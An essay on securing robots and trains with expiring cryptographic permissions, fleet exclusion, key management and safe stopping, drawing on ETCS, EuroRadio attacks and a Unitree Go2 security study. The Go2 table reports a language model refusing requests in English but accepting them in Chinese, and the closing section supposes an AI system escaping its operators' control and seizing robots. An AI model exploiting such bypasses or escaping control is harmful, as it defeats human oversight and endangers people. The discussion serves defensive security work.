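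Excluding a robot mainly protects the others. A thief who has opened its trusted module may still be able to generate the module's permissions and run the motors, but can't use the copied keys to tell the rest of the fleet that a crossing is clear. A healthy robot that has missed a secret also loses these messages, so it should park somewhere safe and turn off its torque.

Each harmless cause of missed heartbeats needs its own remedy. To allow for radio gaps, the operator can lengthen the heartbeat period as far as the attack time allows. If the main battery runs flat, a small reserve battery could power the trusted module and its radio after the motors have stopped. This would take little power because the exchange involves little data and, with one-hour periods, the radio could sleep most of the time. A robot shut out during a repair should still need new approval afterwards, because someone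 could have altered its hardware.

Shutting out a device after one missed heartbeat is easiest to justify for robots left unattended in public places, where a thief could take one away for hours. Theft is rare among robots kept behind locked doors, so false exclusions there may do more harm than the thefts the rule prevents.

### Readmitting a robot

An excluded robot must not be able to rejoin on request, because a captured one could make the same request. In the changing-secret scheme, the operator can enrol a new device at any time by giving it the current secrets. The same step could readmit an old one after an inspection:

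1. The robot stays parked with its torque off.
2. A technician checks the seals and replaces the trusted module if there is any doubt about it.
3. The technician reinstalls the software and gives the robot new keys, and the operator cancels the old ones throughout the fleet.
4. The operator approves the robot, which receives the current secrets over a cable.

Kohnhäuser also proposes physical inspection for PASTA, provided that tampering would leave visible signs on the devices. Attestation can't replace the inspection, because an intruder may have copied the attestation key. A robot needs the new keys even if its hardware looks untouched, because with the old ones, a thief who later learned one current secret could decrypt the messages sent to that robot and learn every later secret.

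No robot, including the leader, should be able to readmit one that has been shut out, because an intruder who controlled one robot could then bring back others. A technician shouldn't be able to do it alone either, because whoever repaired the robot had a chance to tamper with it. A safer rule requires two approvals, one from the technician who inspected the robot and one from a colleague who can confirm why it was offline.

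The operator's enrolment key needs strong protection because it can admit any device. A hardware security module could hold the key and limit its use to, say, ten admissions a day. But if jamming cut every robot in a fleet of 200 off from the others, recovery would then take 20 days. The operator therefore also needs a way to raise the limit with a third person's approval.

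## Trains: authenticated permission to move, in service across countries

Railways already control moving trains with authenticated radio permissions, whereas fleet schemes that shut out silent devices exist mostly in simulation. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre tells each train how far it may go, and the train can brake by itself if valid messages stop arriving. ETCS is part of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which the EU introduced so that trains could cross borders under one signalling system. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026) reports full ETCS deployment in Belgium and Luxembourg but less than 1 percent in Germany. Australia and Thailand also use ETCS.

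ETCS Level 2 is the closest to a cryptographic heartbeat. Trains receive their movement permissions over a continuous radio link, and a line can operate without trackside signals.

### Permission to reach a place

The issuer in Level 2 is a radio block centre, a trackside computer that typically controls trains within about 70 km. A train gets permission as follows:

1. The train passes over balises, small transponders fixed to the track at known positions, and measures how far it has travelled since the last one.
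2. It reports its position to the radio block centre.
3. If the track ahead is clear, the centre sends a movement authority, which states how far the train may go and how fast.
4. The train's ETCS computer monitors the speed and brakes if the driver does not.

A movement authority is like the robot arm's ticket, but it expires at a place instead of a time. Suppose the authority ends 6 km ahead when the radio fails. The train can still safely use those 6 km, because the centre keeps them clear and the train's computer will brake before the end.

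A warehouse robot could hold a similar permission to drive to the end of an aisle. If the Wi-Fi dropped out, the robot would stop at the end of the aisle instead of halfway along, where it would block other robots. But people can walk into an aisle much more easily than onto a railway line, so the robot would still need its own check that the way is clear.

This tolerance slows revocation. Darowski and colleagues note that the centre can extend a movement authority but cannot revoke one, and can shorten it only with the train's cooperation. The train may already be too close to the new end to stop there. Until it accepts the shorter authority, the centre has to treat the whole original distance as taken, much as the grantor of a lease has to wait for it to expire.

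Balises provide a second kind of heartbeat, based on distance travelled. The train has the expected location of the next balise, and if it doesn't detect one there, it can make an emergency stop. Engineers can suppress this reaction near known sources of interference, such as large metal structures.

### When the messages stop

A setting called T_NVCONTACT is the maximum time a train can go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts, according to the EU's railway agency (ERA, *T_NVCONTACT*). A second setting determines whether the reaction is an emergency stop, ordinary braking or nothing.

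Both are "national values", which the *National Values Standard* from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, describes as parameters that the infrastructure manager defines for an area. The same train may therefore respond differently to a lapse after it crosses a border. In Germany, DB Netz (2022), then the manager of the main network, listed a limit of 40 seconds for its Level 2 lines, after which the train is forced to brake with its ordinary service brake.

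At 200 km/h, a train covers 2.2 km during a 40-second countdown. If it then slows at 0.7 m/s², it needs another 2.2 km to stop. A countdown that long would be useless as a safeguard on a robot arm, but it can work for a train because the train is still inside its movement authority. The delay matters when the centre needs to warn the train about something new, such as an obstruction on track it has already cleared the train to use, and cannot get the message through.

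The 40 seconds start when the centre creates a message, not when the train receives it. If a message takes 10 seconds to arrive, only 30 seconds remain before the lapse. So the train can tell how old each message is, the centre sets its clock from the train's first message and timestamps its own messages in the train's time.

### How EuroRadio authenticates a message

A safety protocol called EuroRadio attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to ordinary messages in both directions. UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers that includes Siemens, Alstom and Hitachi Rail, writes the specification. UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS* (2023) describes three levels of secret keys:

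| Key | Who shares it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Transport key | A key management centre and one train or radio block centre | Delivery and cancellation of authentication keys |
| Authentication key | A train and a radio block centre | The start of a connection |
| Session key | The same two | Messages during one connection |

To connect, the train sends a random number. The radio block centre replies with its own random number and a MAC over both. Each side computes the session key from the two numbers and the authentication key, so a correct MAC proves that the other side holds the authentication key. The train checks the centre's MAC and sends one back. If any step fails, the two sides do not connect.

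The arm's gate draws a fresh nonce for every ticket, but EuroRadio uses nonces only at the start of a connection. After that, timestamps protect against replay. Each MAC also covers the receiver's identity and a bit that gives the direction of travel, so nobody can redirect a message to another train or send it back to its sender.

de Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia (2016), in *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols*, modelled this exchange in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while treating its cryptography as unbreakable. The keys stayed secret, and the protocol had most of the properties they checked for. They found two gaps. An attacker could forge emergency messages, and could delete messages without either side noticing.

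A message can be deleted without the train noticing because timestamps show the order of messages but not whether one is missing. Consecutive numbers, which PROFIsafe uses, would reveal the gap. Any later valid message also resets the T_NVCONTACT countdown, so a heartbeat can continue even when an important message is lost. The centre therefore has to request an acknowledgement of each important message, and a robot's issuer should do the same when it sends a lower speed limit.

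### Who makes the keys, and how they cross borders

Each train and radio block centre belongs to a key management domain. According to Darowski and colleagues, a key management centre creates and distributes the authentication keys for its domain, and coordinates with other domains' centres when a train needs to run abroad. For instance, before a Belgian train can use Level 2 in the Netherlands, it must share keys with the Dutch radio block centres on its route. Without shared keys, the train can't open a connection, so it can't receive a movement authority by radio.

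If 500 trains each share a separate key with each of 20 radio block centres, the railway needs 10,000 keys, and opening one more centre means installing a new key on all 500 trains. Using one key for several centres reduces the work, but then a key stolen from one centre affects the others that share it. *TRAKS* (Thomas, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) proposes a different key management scheme to simplify this work and make cross-border running easier.

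Railways originally distributed keys off-line, outside the radio network. UNISIG's *KMC-ETCS Entity Off-line KM FIS* (2023) still specifies this method, with commands to add a key, delete it or change its validity period. The transport key protects these deliveries, but Darowski and colleagues found it unclear how the first secret should reach a train. Any system that protects each new key with an earlier one has this problem, and a robot maker can solve it by installing the first key in the factory.

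The on-line alternative dates from December 2015, when UNISIG issued the first version of what is now its *On-line Key Management FFFIS* (2023). Trains and radio block centres connect to their key management centre over Transport Layer Security (TLS), so nobody has to visit each train. The first version also allowed pre-shared secrets to protect this connection, but UNISIG now recommends certificates for new equipment and keeps the shared secrets only for compatibility.

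An authentication key can have an expiry date, but the train and the centre check it only before they connect, so the connection continues if the key expires during a journey. This prevents a late key renewal from stopping a moving train. The centre loses little control, since it can always stop extending the train's movement authority. A robot could similarly check the issuer's key only at the start of a shift to avoid stopping mid-task, provided that the tickets themselves still expire.

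### An old cipher and a growing pile of messages

EuroRadio computes its MAC with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher published in 1977 that encrypts 64 bits at a time. The sender cuts a message into 64-bit blocks *X*₁, *X*₂, … and works through them in order:

*H*ᵢ = *E*(*K*₁, *H*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *X*ᵢ),

where *E* is DES encryption, *K*₁ is one part of the session key and *H*₀ is zero. The last block also goes through two more DES steps with the key's other parts, *K*₂ and *K*₃. The result is the MAC.

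However long the message, everything before those extra steps ends up in a single 64-bit value. There are *N* = 2⁶⁴ such values, or about 18 billion billion, so sooner or later two different messages under the same key will produce the same one. This is called a collision. Among *M* messages there are about *M*²/2 pairs that could collide, and the probability of at least one collision is about

*P* = 1 − e^(−*M*²/2*N*).

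With 610 million messages, *P* is 1 percent. Doubling the number of messages makes a collision about four times as likely, because the number of pairs grows with the square of *M*. Changing the key resets the count, because a collision helps an attacker only if both messages used the same key.

Chothia, Ordean and colleagues (2017) showed in *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* that EuroRadio might not survive an occasional collision, though a well-designed protocol would. In a laboratory demonstration with messages they had generated themselves, a collision let them forge a movement authority that a train would have accepted. A false authority could send a train into an occupied stretch of track.

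They judged that the weakness posed no immediate danger, because trains send little data and change session keys often. They estimated that a single train sending 32-byte messages at 10 kilobits a second, and never changing its key, would take 23 days to reach a 1 percent chance of an attack. However, the 23-day figure matches a rate of 10 kilobytes a second. At 10 kilobits, the same calculation gives about 180 days, so an attack on one train is even less likely than they thought.

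Their estimate for a whole country does use kilobits. They assumed 4,000 trains a day, each with a ten-hour session of about 1.4 million messages. Someone who could monitor all this traffic would have a 1 percent chance of a usable collision within 45 days and about 50 percent within eight years. RSSB and the British infrastructure manager, Network Rail, agreed that such monitoring was theoretically possible but thought it would be harder than breaking into a key management centre or bribing staff. That is a good reason to guard those centres as closely as any issuer's signing key.

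Chothia and colleagues ranked four repairs from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Keep EuroRadio away from uses that send a lot of data, such as monitoring a train's condition.
2. Start a new session, with a new key, after a fixed number of messages.
3. Replace the MAC algorithm.
4. Merge EuroRadio with the protocol above it, so that one layer handles both authentication and replay.

The second repair would limit each session to 4,496 messages, a figure calculated to keep the chance of a collision at one in a million for an attacker who watches 5,000 sessions a day for a year. Radio block centres could enforce the limit without any change to the trains. But a train would reach the limit in just under two minutes at the data rate assumed in the national estimate, or in about twelve and a half hours at one message every ten seconds, so the repair is practical only if trains send messages infrequently.

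Replacing the algorithm would be a more lasting solution and would not slow anything down. In their tests, the EuroRadio MAC took 10.3 microseconds, a MAC based on the newer cipher AES took 8.6, and one based on the hash function SHA-256 took 4.6. But both ends of every connection must use the same algorithm. EuroRadio includes a step for choosing an algorithm when a connection starts, but only one is available, so a railway would have to update its trains and radio block centres together.

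A robot's fast heartbeat would raise the risk of a collision in such a MAC much faster than a train's messages do. At 100 permissions a second, a robot that never changed its key would have a one-in-a-million chance of a collision after 17 hours and a 1 percent chance after 71 days. With 128-bit blocks and a tag of the same length, reaching 1 percent would take about 800 million years. There is no reason to build new robots with 64-bit blocks. They should also be able to accept a second algorithm before they stop using the first, since a fleet can't always be updated in one night.

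### What the current specifications changed

UNISIG's July 2023 version of EuroRadio still computes a 64-bit MAC with DES. The main change is the addition of TLS around it. UNISIG's *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (2023) requires TLS to use modern algorithms, and both the train and the radio block centre must prove their identities with certificates. An attacker would have to defeat TLS before they could exploit a weakness in the old MAC.

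PROFINET's security extensions protect PROFIsafe in much the same way. According to UNISIG, keeping security in a separate layer lets engineers update it without seeking new approval for the safety functions, which makes it easier to replace an algorithm during a train's long working life. The protection ends where the TLS connection ends, and UNISIG explicitly excludes risks inside the train's and the centre's computers.

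Most of today's Level 2 trains don't benefit from the new requirements yet because they communicate over GSM-R, a railway version of second-generation mobile telephony. The requirements are meant for GSM-R's 5G-based successor, the Future Railway Mobile Communication System (FRMCS), and don't apply to ETCS over GSM-R's packet data service. Darowski and colleagues expect the old authentication keys to disappear once railways have moved fully to FRMCS. Until then, the DES-based MAC protects movement authorities on existing lines, and the only encryption is GSM-R's own, which is weak.

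Certificate problems can also stop trains. If TLS fails, the new layer blocks communication, unless that would conflict with a safety requirement. UNISIG recommends that certificates last six months and be renewed one month before they expire, with an alarm if renewal fails. That leaves a month to fix the problem before a train can no longer connect.

Cancelling a stolen certificate takes time too. Trains and centres must fetch the list of cancelled certificates at least once every 24 hours, so they may accept a stolen certificate for up to a day after it is cancelled. UNISIG recommends that each list remain valid for a month, so equipment that cannot download a new list might rely on an old one for much longer.

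Work on the wider railway continues at Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, which released an updated *Secure Communication Specification* (2026) that also builds on TLS. The partnership's *Migration Guideline* (2026) refers to UNISIG's new security layer and on-line key management. Even so, Darowski and colleagues calculate that weaknesses in GSM-R and the balises would persist in ERTMS's planned future forms. They found that moving fully to Level 2 would improve security the most. Balises mainly report position in Level 2, but in Level 1 they can also carry the permission to move.

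### Stop signals that anyone can send

Poland's older radio-stop signal is not authenticated, so a train that receives it over the analogue railway radio brakes no matter who sent it. In August 2023, unauthorised people broadcast the signal and halted trains.

The signal lets railway staff who see a danger stop every nearby train at once, and requiring a key would slow them down or leave some of them unable to act. Its designers accepted the risk of false stops so that staff could stop trains quickly. ETCS makes a milder version of this trade-off. In the version that Chothia and colleagues analysed, emergency stop messages carried no MAC, but a train accepted them only during an authenticated connection, and a message cancelling a stop needed a MAC. UNISIG also leaves requests to end a connection unprotected, because a false one "impacts only on availability".

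This reasoning works because a train is usually safe when it stands still. The exceptions mostly depend on where it stops, such as in a tunnel during a fire. A wheeled warehouse robot is also usually safe when stopped, and a false stop wastes working time. But if a robot is holding a patient, or walks and falls when its motors lose power, a forged stop can injure someone just as a forged permission can. Such a robot should authenticate stop commands that arrive by radio. A wired emergency stop button needs no cryptographic key, because the person pressing it must be next to the robot.

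Authenticating the stop command doesn't prevent an attacker from stopping a train by jamming its radio. On a German Level 2 line, a train brakes if it loses the radio link for 40 seconds. The attacker has to block the link for that long, whereas one short broadcast was enough in Poland.

### The dispute over Newag's trains

In a different Polish case, the stop may have come from inside the trains. An independent workshop, SPS, had won a contract to service Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag. Several of the trains would not start afterwards, though nothing appeared to be broken. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to examine the software.

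In December 2023, the researchers reported finding code that disabled the trains under certain conditions. Some versions contained the coordinates of competitors' workshops and locked a train that had spent a set number of days at one of them. Others reacted when someone replaced a component. The researchers also found an undocumented way to unlock the trains from the driver's cab.

Newag denied putting any such locks in its software, called the accusation slander by competitors and suggested that someone else had tampered with the trains. It then sued the researchers and SPS, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition. The litigation was still going on at the end of 2024, and no court had decided who was responsible for the code.

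Whoever wrote it, the code worked like a heartbeat, letting the trains run only while an unpublished test kept passing. The operator owned the trains but could not see or change the test. In ETCS, by contrast, anyone can read the rules for what happens when permission to move lapses, and the infrastructure manager publishes the settings. The locks on the Newag trains also needed no remote issuer or stolen key, so protecting the keys would not have prevented them.

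A cryptographic heartbeat would make this kind of dispute easier to start, because the robot would already contain a legitimate way to disable it. A manufacturer could withhold tickets from a robot that had visited an independent repairer and call this a safety measure. The purchase contract should therefore list every condition that can stop the robot, and the robot should record the reason for each stop in a log its owner can read. The owner also needs the right to have an independent expert compare the installed software with that list, which is the work that led Newag to sue.

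## Robots on sale: keys, falls and the law

A humanoid robot that loses power falls over and a drone drops out of the air, whereas a stopped train usually stands safely on its rails. Cutting the torque when the heartbeat lapses can therefore injure the people the heartbeat should protect. These robots need to keep their motors under control for a little longer while they stop. They also need keys that an intruder cannot copy from one robot to the next.

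### Falling, crouching and hovering

Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall is leaning by 5 degrees when its heartbeat lapses and brakes lock its joints. If it topples like a rigid rod of length *L* with evenly spread weight, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later. Its head lands at

*v* = √(3*gL*) ≈ 7.1 metres per second,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The robot could hit anyone within 1.7 metres. If it first crouched to half its height, its head would land at 5.0 metres per second, and the floor area it could hit would shrink to a quarter.

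In a report on future humanoid standards, the engineering association IEEE (2025) warns that braked, unpowered joints are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm but not necessarily for a humanoid, which may be unstable in a locked pose. The report ranks robots by their best possible response to a fault or emergency stop. The lowest-ranked robots cut all power at once, and the next brake their joints. Better ones curl up to take less space, whatever is around them. Robots ranked above these look at their surroundings and plan a quick move to a safe state, and some have enough reserve power to finish the move after the main supply fails. The highest-ranked robots always move so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone, for instance by keeping a pose from which they would fall away from people.

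A drone has even less room for error. If it loses power 20 metres up, it hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying forward at 10 metres per second, it lands about 20 metres ahead. A controlled descent from that height at 2 metres per second takes ten seconds, so the drone needs that much reserve power and a clear place to land.

The three main responses correspond roughly to the stop categories for industrial machines:

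| Response | Fixed arm | Humanoid | Drone | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove power | Stops, but may sag without brakes | Falls | Drops | Only the switch and any brakes |
| Make a controlled stop, then remove power | Brakes along its path | Crouches or sits | Lands | The controller, its sensors and the power supply, for seconds |
| Hold position under power | Stays where it is | Stands and keeps balancing | Hovers until the battery runs low | The same parts, for as long as the robot waits |

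Holding position is useful when a person comes too close, because a humanoid that crouches might bump into them. But if the heartbeat lapsed because the controller or battery is failing, holding position only postpones the problem. A four-legged robot is easier to stop safely, since it can lie down on its belly and then lose power without falling.

### Standards that stop short of the fall

The main standard for industrial robots, revised in February 2025, covers emergency stops, protective stops and normal stops. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the normal stop, used for example at the end of a shift, is now a safety function. The change should discourage workers from misusing the emergency stop. IBF Solutions also says the normal stop should not release the load unintentionally. A stop triggered by a missed heartbeat needs the same precaution, because a gripper that opens when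 torque is cut could drop whatever the robot is holding.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* also has new clauses on cybersecurity where it affects safety. It excludes flying robots and consumer products. The British standards body BSI points out that the standard doesn't address the risks of mobility, and that no ISO standard covered industrial robots that balance actively.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill that gap. It applies to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

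The draft's published scope doesn't prescribe a safe state, and a separate part will deal with fitting the robots into particular applications. The scope also excludes drones, household robots and workplaces open to the public, so a company that sells a humanoid for homes could follow the finished standard only by choice.

IEEE points out that most safety standards require that "no new hazards shall be introduced during a stop", but a walking robot may have to take another step or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. The drafters will have to resolve this conflict.

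### Who controls the robot while it stops

A controlled crouch needs motor power for a second or two after the lapse. If the main computer performs the crouch, an intruder who has taken over that computer decides what the motors do in the meantime. In two seconds, a robot walking at 1 metre per second covers 2 metres, and its arms can move much faster. A safer sequence is:

1. When the heartbeat lapses, the gate blocks all commands from the main computer.
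2. A small protected controller takes over, reads its own tilt and joint sensors, and lowers the robot.
3. A separate timer removes the torque after, say, two seconds, whether or not the robot has finished.

The protected controller is harder to build than a module that only compares a speed with a limit. IEEE notes that recovering balance takes sensing, modelling, planning and control, and that engineers have no standard tests for it. Ordinary safety ratings are based on equipment failures per hour, but a crouch can fail on a slope or a loose rug even when every part works. IEEE therefore considers success rates a better measure.

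The crouch must have a high success rate. If it works 99 percent of the time, a fleet of 200 humanoids that each make three unwanted stops a year will still have six falls a year, compared with about one every 20 months if it works 99.9 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how quickly hardware interlocks respond, and how often and how fast a robot's fallback routine succeeds after testers introduce a fault.

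Curling up requires only the robot's own joint and tilt sensors. A planned retreat also relies on cameras and a model of the room, which an intruder may have fed false data. After a suspected intrusion, curling up is therefore the better choice, even if the robot ends up blocking a doorway.

When a remote ticket is about to expire, the robot can put down its load and sit before it loses torque, so it needs the emergency crouch mainly when the fast local heartbeat fails.

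### Ten weaknesses in a robot dog

A protected stop would be a large improvement on the security of some robots now on sale. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that universities, startups and hobbyists use widely. They studied its wireless setup, phone app, cloud service and main board, and found ten weaknesses, which the table combines into eight classes.

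| Part | Weakness | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless setup | Every unit uses the same fixed key and the same opening message | Someone nearby can pose as the owner's app | A separate key for each robot and a fresh challenge each time |
| Wi-Fi settings | Only that shared key protects the password | An intruder can join the robot's network | Temporary keys for each session |
| Cloud connection | The app doesn't check the server's identity | An intruder can read and change traffic | Strict certificate checks |
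| Operating system | Owners need not change a weak factory password | An intruder can control the software | A forced change at first use |
| Phone app | It relays commands from other apps on the phone | A malicious app can move the robot | Authentication of the sender, or no relay |
| Account system | The robot cannot prove which device it is | Someone else can claim it or remove its owner | A secret tied to each robot, and proof of ownership |
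| Language model | It accepts requests in Chinese that it refuses in English | It gives abusive replies | The same safeguards in every language |
| Main board | Anyone with physical access can copy and replace the firmware | An intruder can gain lasting control | Signed firmware that the robot checks at start-up |

Huang and colleagues give stronger evidence for some of their claims than for others. They print the app code that contains the fixed key and show the robot's firmware being copied. They show the language model producing insults and unsafe conversation, but not causing dangerous movement. They describe how someone could take over an account, but don't report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded.

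Huang and colleagues treat the start-up check as the foundation for the other repairs, because an intruder who can replace the firmware can bypass every other protection. They also recommend separating conversation from the controls that move the robot.

They report no reply from Unitree and don't give the software version they tested. In September 2025, after other researchers published a similar Bluetooth weakness in its robots, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon release them. It is unclear from the paper whether those fixes cover any of the ten weaknesses.

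Other humanoids vary widely in how well they are defended against attacks. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies and matched 39 kinds of attack with 35 defences. They scored three humanoids, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility Robotics' Digit, at between 39.9 and 79.5 percent. The score weights a robot's defences by the risks they address and isn't the probability that an attack would fail. The researchers knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid. They recommend hard limits at the control level with automatic recovery, which is close to what a motor gate and a protected crouch would provide.

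Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity.

### One key for every robot

The Go2's fixed key protects wireless setup, not a motor heartbeat. But if a manufacturer used one fixed heartbeat key for every robot of a model, a single theft would defeat the heartbeat in all of them. The thief could compute a valid message authentication code (MAC) for any command to keep running. A nonce wouldn't help, because the thief could also compute the right answer to each new number.

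Suppose each robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that someone opens it and extracts its key. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of robots, the chance of at least one extraction in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The table shows how many robots would be exposed in an average year.

| Robots sold | Chance of at least one extraction | Exposed with separate keys | Exposed with one shared key |
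|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 | About 950 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | About 63,000 |

If a company sells ten times as many robots, the number exposed rises tenfold when each robot has its own key, but 66-fold when they all share one. Putting a key in a phone app is even worse, because anyone can download the app without buying a robot.

A shared key is also hard to cancel because the manufacturer has to replace it in every robot. Any robot that misses the update either stops or stays exposed. If each robot has its own key, the issuer can refuse tickets to a stolen one without affecting the rest.

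Manufacturers can give each robot its own key cheaply. One method derives the key from a master secret and the robot's serial number:

*K*ᵢ = MAC(*K*_master, serial number *i*).

Each robot stores only its own key, *K*ᵢ, from which nobody can work out the master secret or another robot's key. The master secret still needs strong protection in the factory, because anyone who stole it could compute every key. A stronger method avoids the master secret by having each robot's security chip generate its own key pair. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key, and the private key never leaves the robot.

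### Secure start-up is not a heartbeat

Manufacturers can already buy hardware that stores such keys. In June 2026, Infineon presented its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) with Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for humanoids and other robots. NVIDIA has extended Halos, its safety programme for self-driving cars, to robots.

A TPM can support secure start-up and device identity, which together would address some of the Go2's most serious weaknesses. Start-up code that accepts only signed firmware would reject an intruder's version, and a key unique to each robot would let the cloud service tell the real robot from an impostor.

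Neither function removes torque if an intruder takes over the walking software after a normal start. Stopping the robot in that case still requires a trusted module and a gate that the walking software can't bypass. A buyer should therefore ask which component removes the torque, what triggers it, and whether the main computer can overrule it, since a list of security chips doesn't include this information.

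### What "quantum-resilient" covers

Robot hardware increasingly carries labels such as "quantum-resilient". A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve and RSA signatures that most devices use today, which would let an intruder forge tickets, certificates and software updates. MACs are much less vulnerable because finding a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, so a robot's fast local heartbeat could stay as it is.

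A chip's "quantum-resistant" label may apply to only one of its functions. Infineon's SLB 9672, for example, checks its firmware updates with XMSS, a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions. This protects the chip's firmware but doesn't add quantum resistance to the robot's tickets or certificates.

XMSS would also be a poor choice for tickets, because each key can sign only a limited number of messages. A common version allows 2²⁰ signatures, or about a million. An issuer that signed one ticket a minute for each of 1,000 robots would use up that key in 17.5 hours. The limit doesn't matter for software updates, because they are rare.

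For tickets, a more practical option is ML-DSA, a signature scheme standardized by the US agency NIST and based on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its strongest version has 4,627-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Signing one ticket a minute would add only about 77 bytes a second, but signing 100 permissions a second would add 463 kilobytes a second, which is another reason to use MACs for the fast heartbeat.

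Lattice schemes came under new scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the algorithm needs vastly more computation against NIST's current standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the work doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, though.

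In its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* of December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk and critical systems. A system whose key can stop or release thousands of robots belongs in that group.

There are reasons to hurry besides quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses affecting some cryptographic systems already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But a robot bought today may work for 15 years, and its designer can't know which algorithms will still be safe by then.

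### Replacing keys over a robot's life

A forged ticket is useful only while robots still accept the issuer's key. An intruder who recorded today's tickets and broke their signatures in 2040 would gain nothing if the robots had switched to a new key by then. The public key that authorises software updates is more critical, because anyone who can forge an update's signature can replace everything else. The manufacturer often fixes this key in the hardware, so it may have to stay secure for as long as the robot is in use.

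CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. For a robot, this could work as follows:

1. The factory installs two public keys for updates, one for a lattice scheme and one for a hash-based scheme. The robot accepts an update only if both signatures are valid.
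2. Each ticket names its signature scheme, and the signature covers that name, so an intruder can't relabel the ticket.
3. To change schemes, the issuer sends the new public key in a signed update and waits until each robot confirms that it can check new tickets.
4. The robot then deletes the old key and raises a counter that prevents anyone from reinstalling older software.

An intruder has to break both signature schemes if the robot requires both signatures, but only the weaker scheme if it accepts either one. Any period in which old and new tickets both work should therefore be short.

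A robot that spends two years in storage could miss a change of ticket keys and reject every new ticket. It would stay safely without torque, but its owner would need a way to update it. The update keys allow this because they stay the same when the ticket keys change. If an advance in mathematics broke one of the two update schemes, the other would still protect the robot while the manufacturer arranged a repair.

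### What machinery law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Where the risks warrant it, the control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

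These rules affect how a heartbeat may work, though they don't mention heartbeats. ISO (2025) matches clauses of the industrial robot standard to legal requirements, and it matches the clauses on holding position and power loss to the requirement on failure of the power supply. The new Regulation extends that requirement to network connections, so losing one must not create a dangerous situation. A humanoid that fell on someone because its tickets stopped arriving would probably break this rule. It would also be hard to argue that one fixed key for a whole product line is adequate protection.

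The Regulation comes closest to remote disabling in its rules for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, these machines must have a function that lets a human supervisor receive information from them and stop them remotely or send them to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the working area, directly or indirectly. The rules give control to this supervisor and don't require a switch for the manufacturer or a government.

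China is preparing rules specifically for humanoid robots. A draft plan in August 2026 proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including rules for unique identifiers (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On December 2, the industry ministry announced a planned mandatory standard on ethical design. It would give each robot a unique code that nobody can alter and require that users be able to switch off a robot's emotional mode with one button (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). Eight other planned mandatory standards cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety.

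The announcement doesn't mention a remote stop, but a unique code would make one easier to introduce, because an authority must be able to identify a robot to stop it without stopping others.

### Who should hold the stop key

There is little dispute about stopping a robot locally. The trusted module should stop it when a person is in danger, and anyone beside it should be able to press a stop button. The disagreement is about the slower remote permission.

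Manufacturers have a good case for holding that key. They usually learn about a dangerous fault first, and could stop every affected robot within minutes instead of waiting for thousands of owners to read a recall notice. They can also afford better protection for the key than a small workshop can. And an owner who holds the key may be tempted to keep a faulty robot running when there are orders to fill.

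But a manufacturer that holds the key could use it for reasons other than safety. It could stop robots whose owners use independent repairers, as Newag was accused of doing with its trains, or whose owners refuse a new subscription. If the manufacturer went bankrupt, every robot it had sold could stop. A single key for all its customers would also be a far more attractive target for attackers than a separate key for each owner.

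A government could act when both the owner and the manufacturer had failed, for example if a criminal group or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control took over robots from several companies. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted expiring permissions for this kind of emergency. A government could also decide that a robot was too dangerous to use in public, even if its owner and manufacturer were making money from it.

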